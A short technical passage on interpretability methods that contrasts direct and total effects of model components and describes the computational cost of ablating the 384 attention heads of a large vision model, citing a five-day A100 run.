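Measuring both the direct and the total effect of a component often helps. A small direct effect with a large total effect means the component works mainly through later layers. If the direct effect is large and the total effect small, later layers are probably cancelling the component's output or making up for its absence.

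Total effects take the most computation when there are many components to test. Ablating each of the Large model's 384 heads separately takes 384 partial reruns for every image. Routed effects need no reruns, but they can still be slow to compute because there are so many paths. Gandelsman and colleagues took five days on one A100 graphics processor to ablate routed effects layer by layer in the Large model, using a tenth of the ImageNet validation set.
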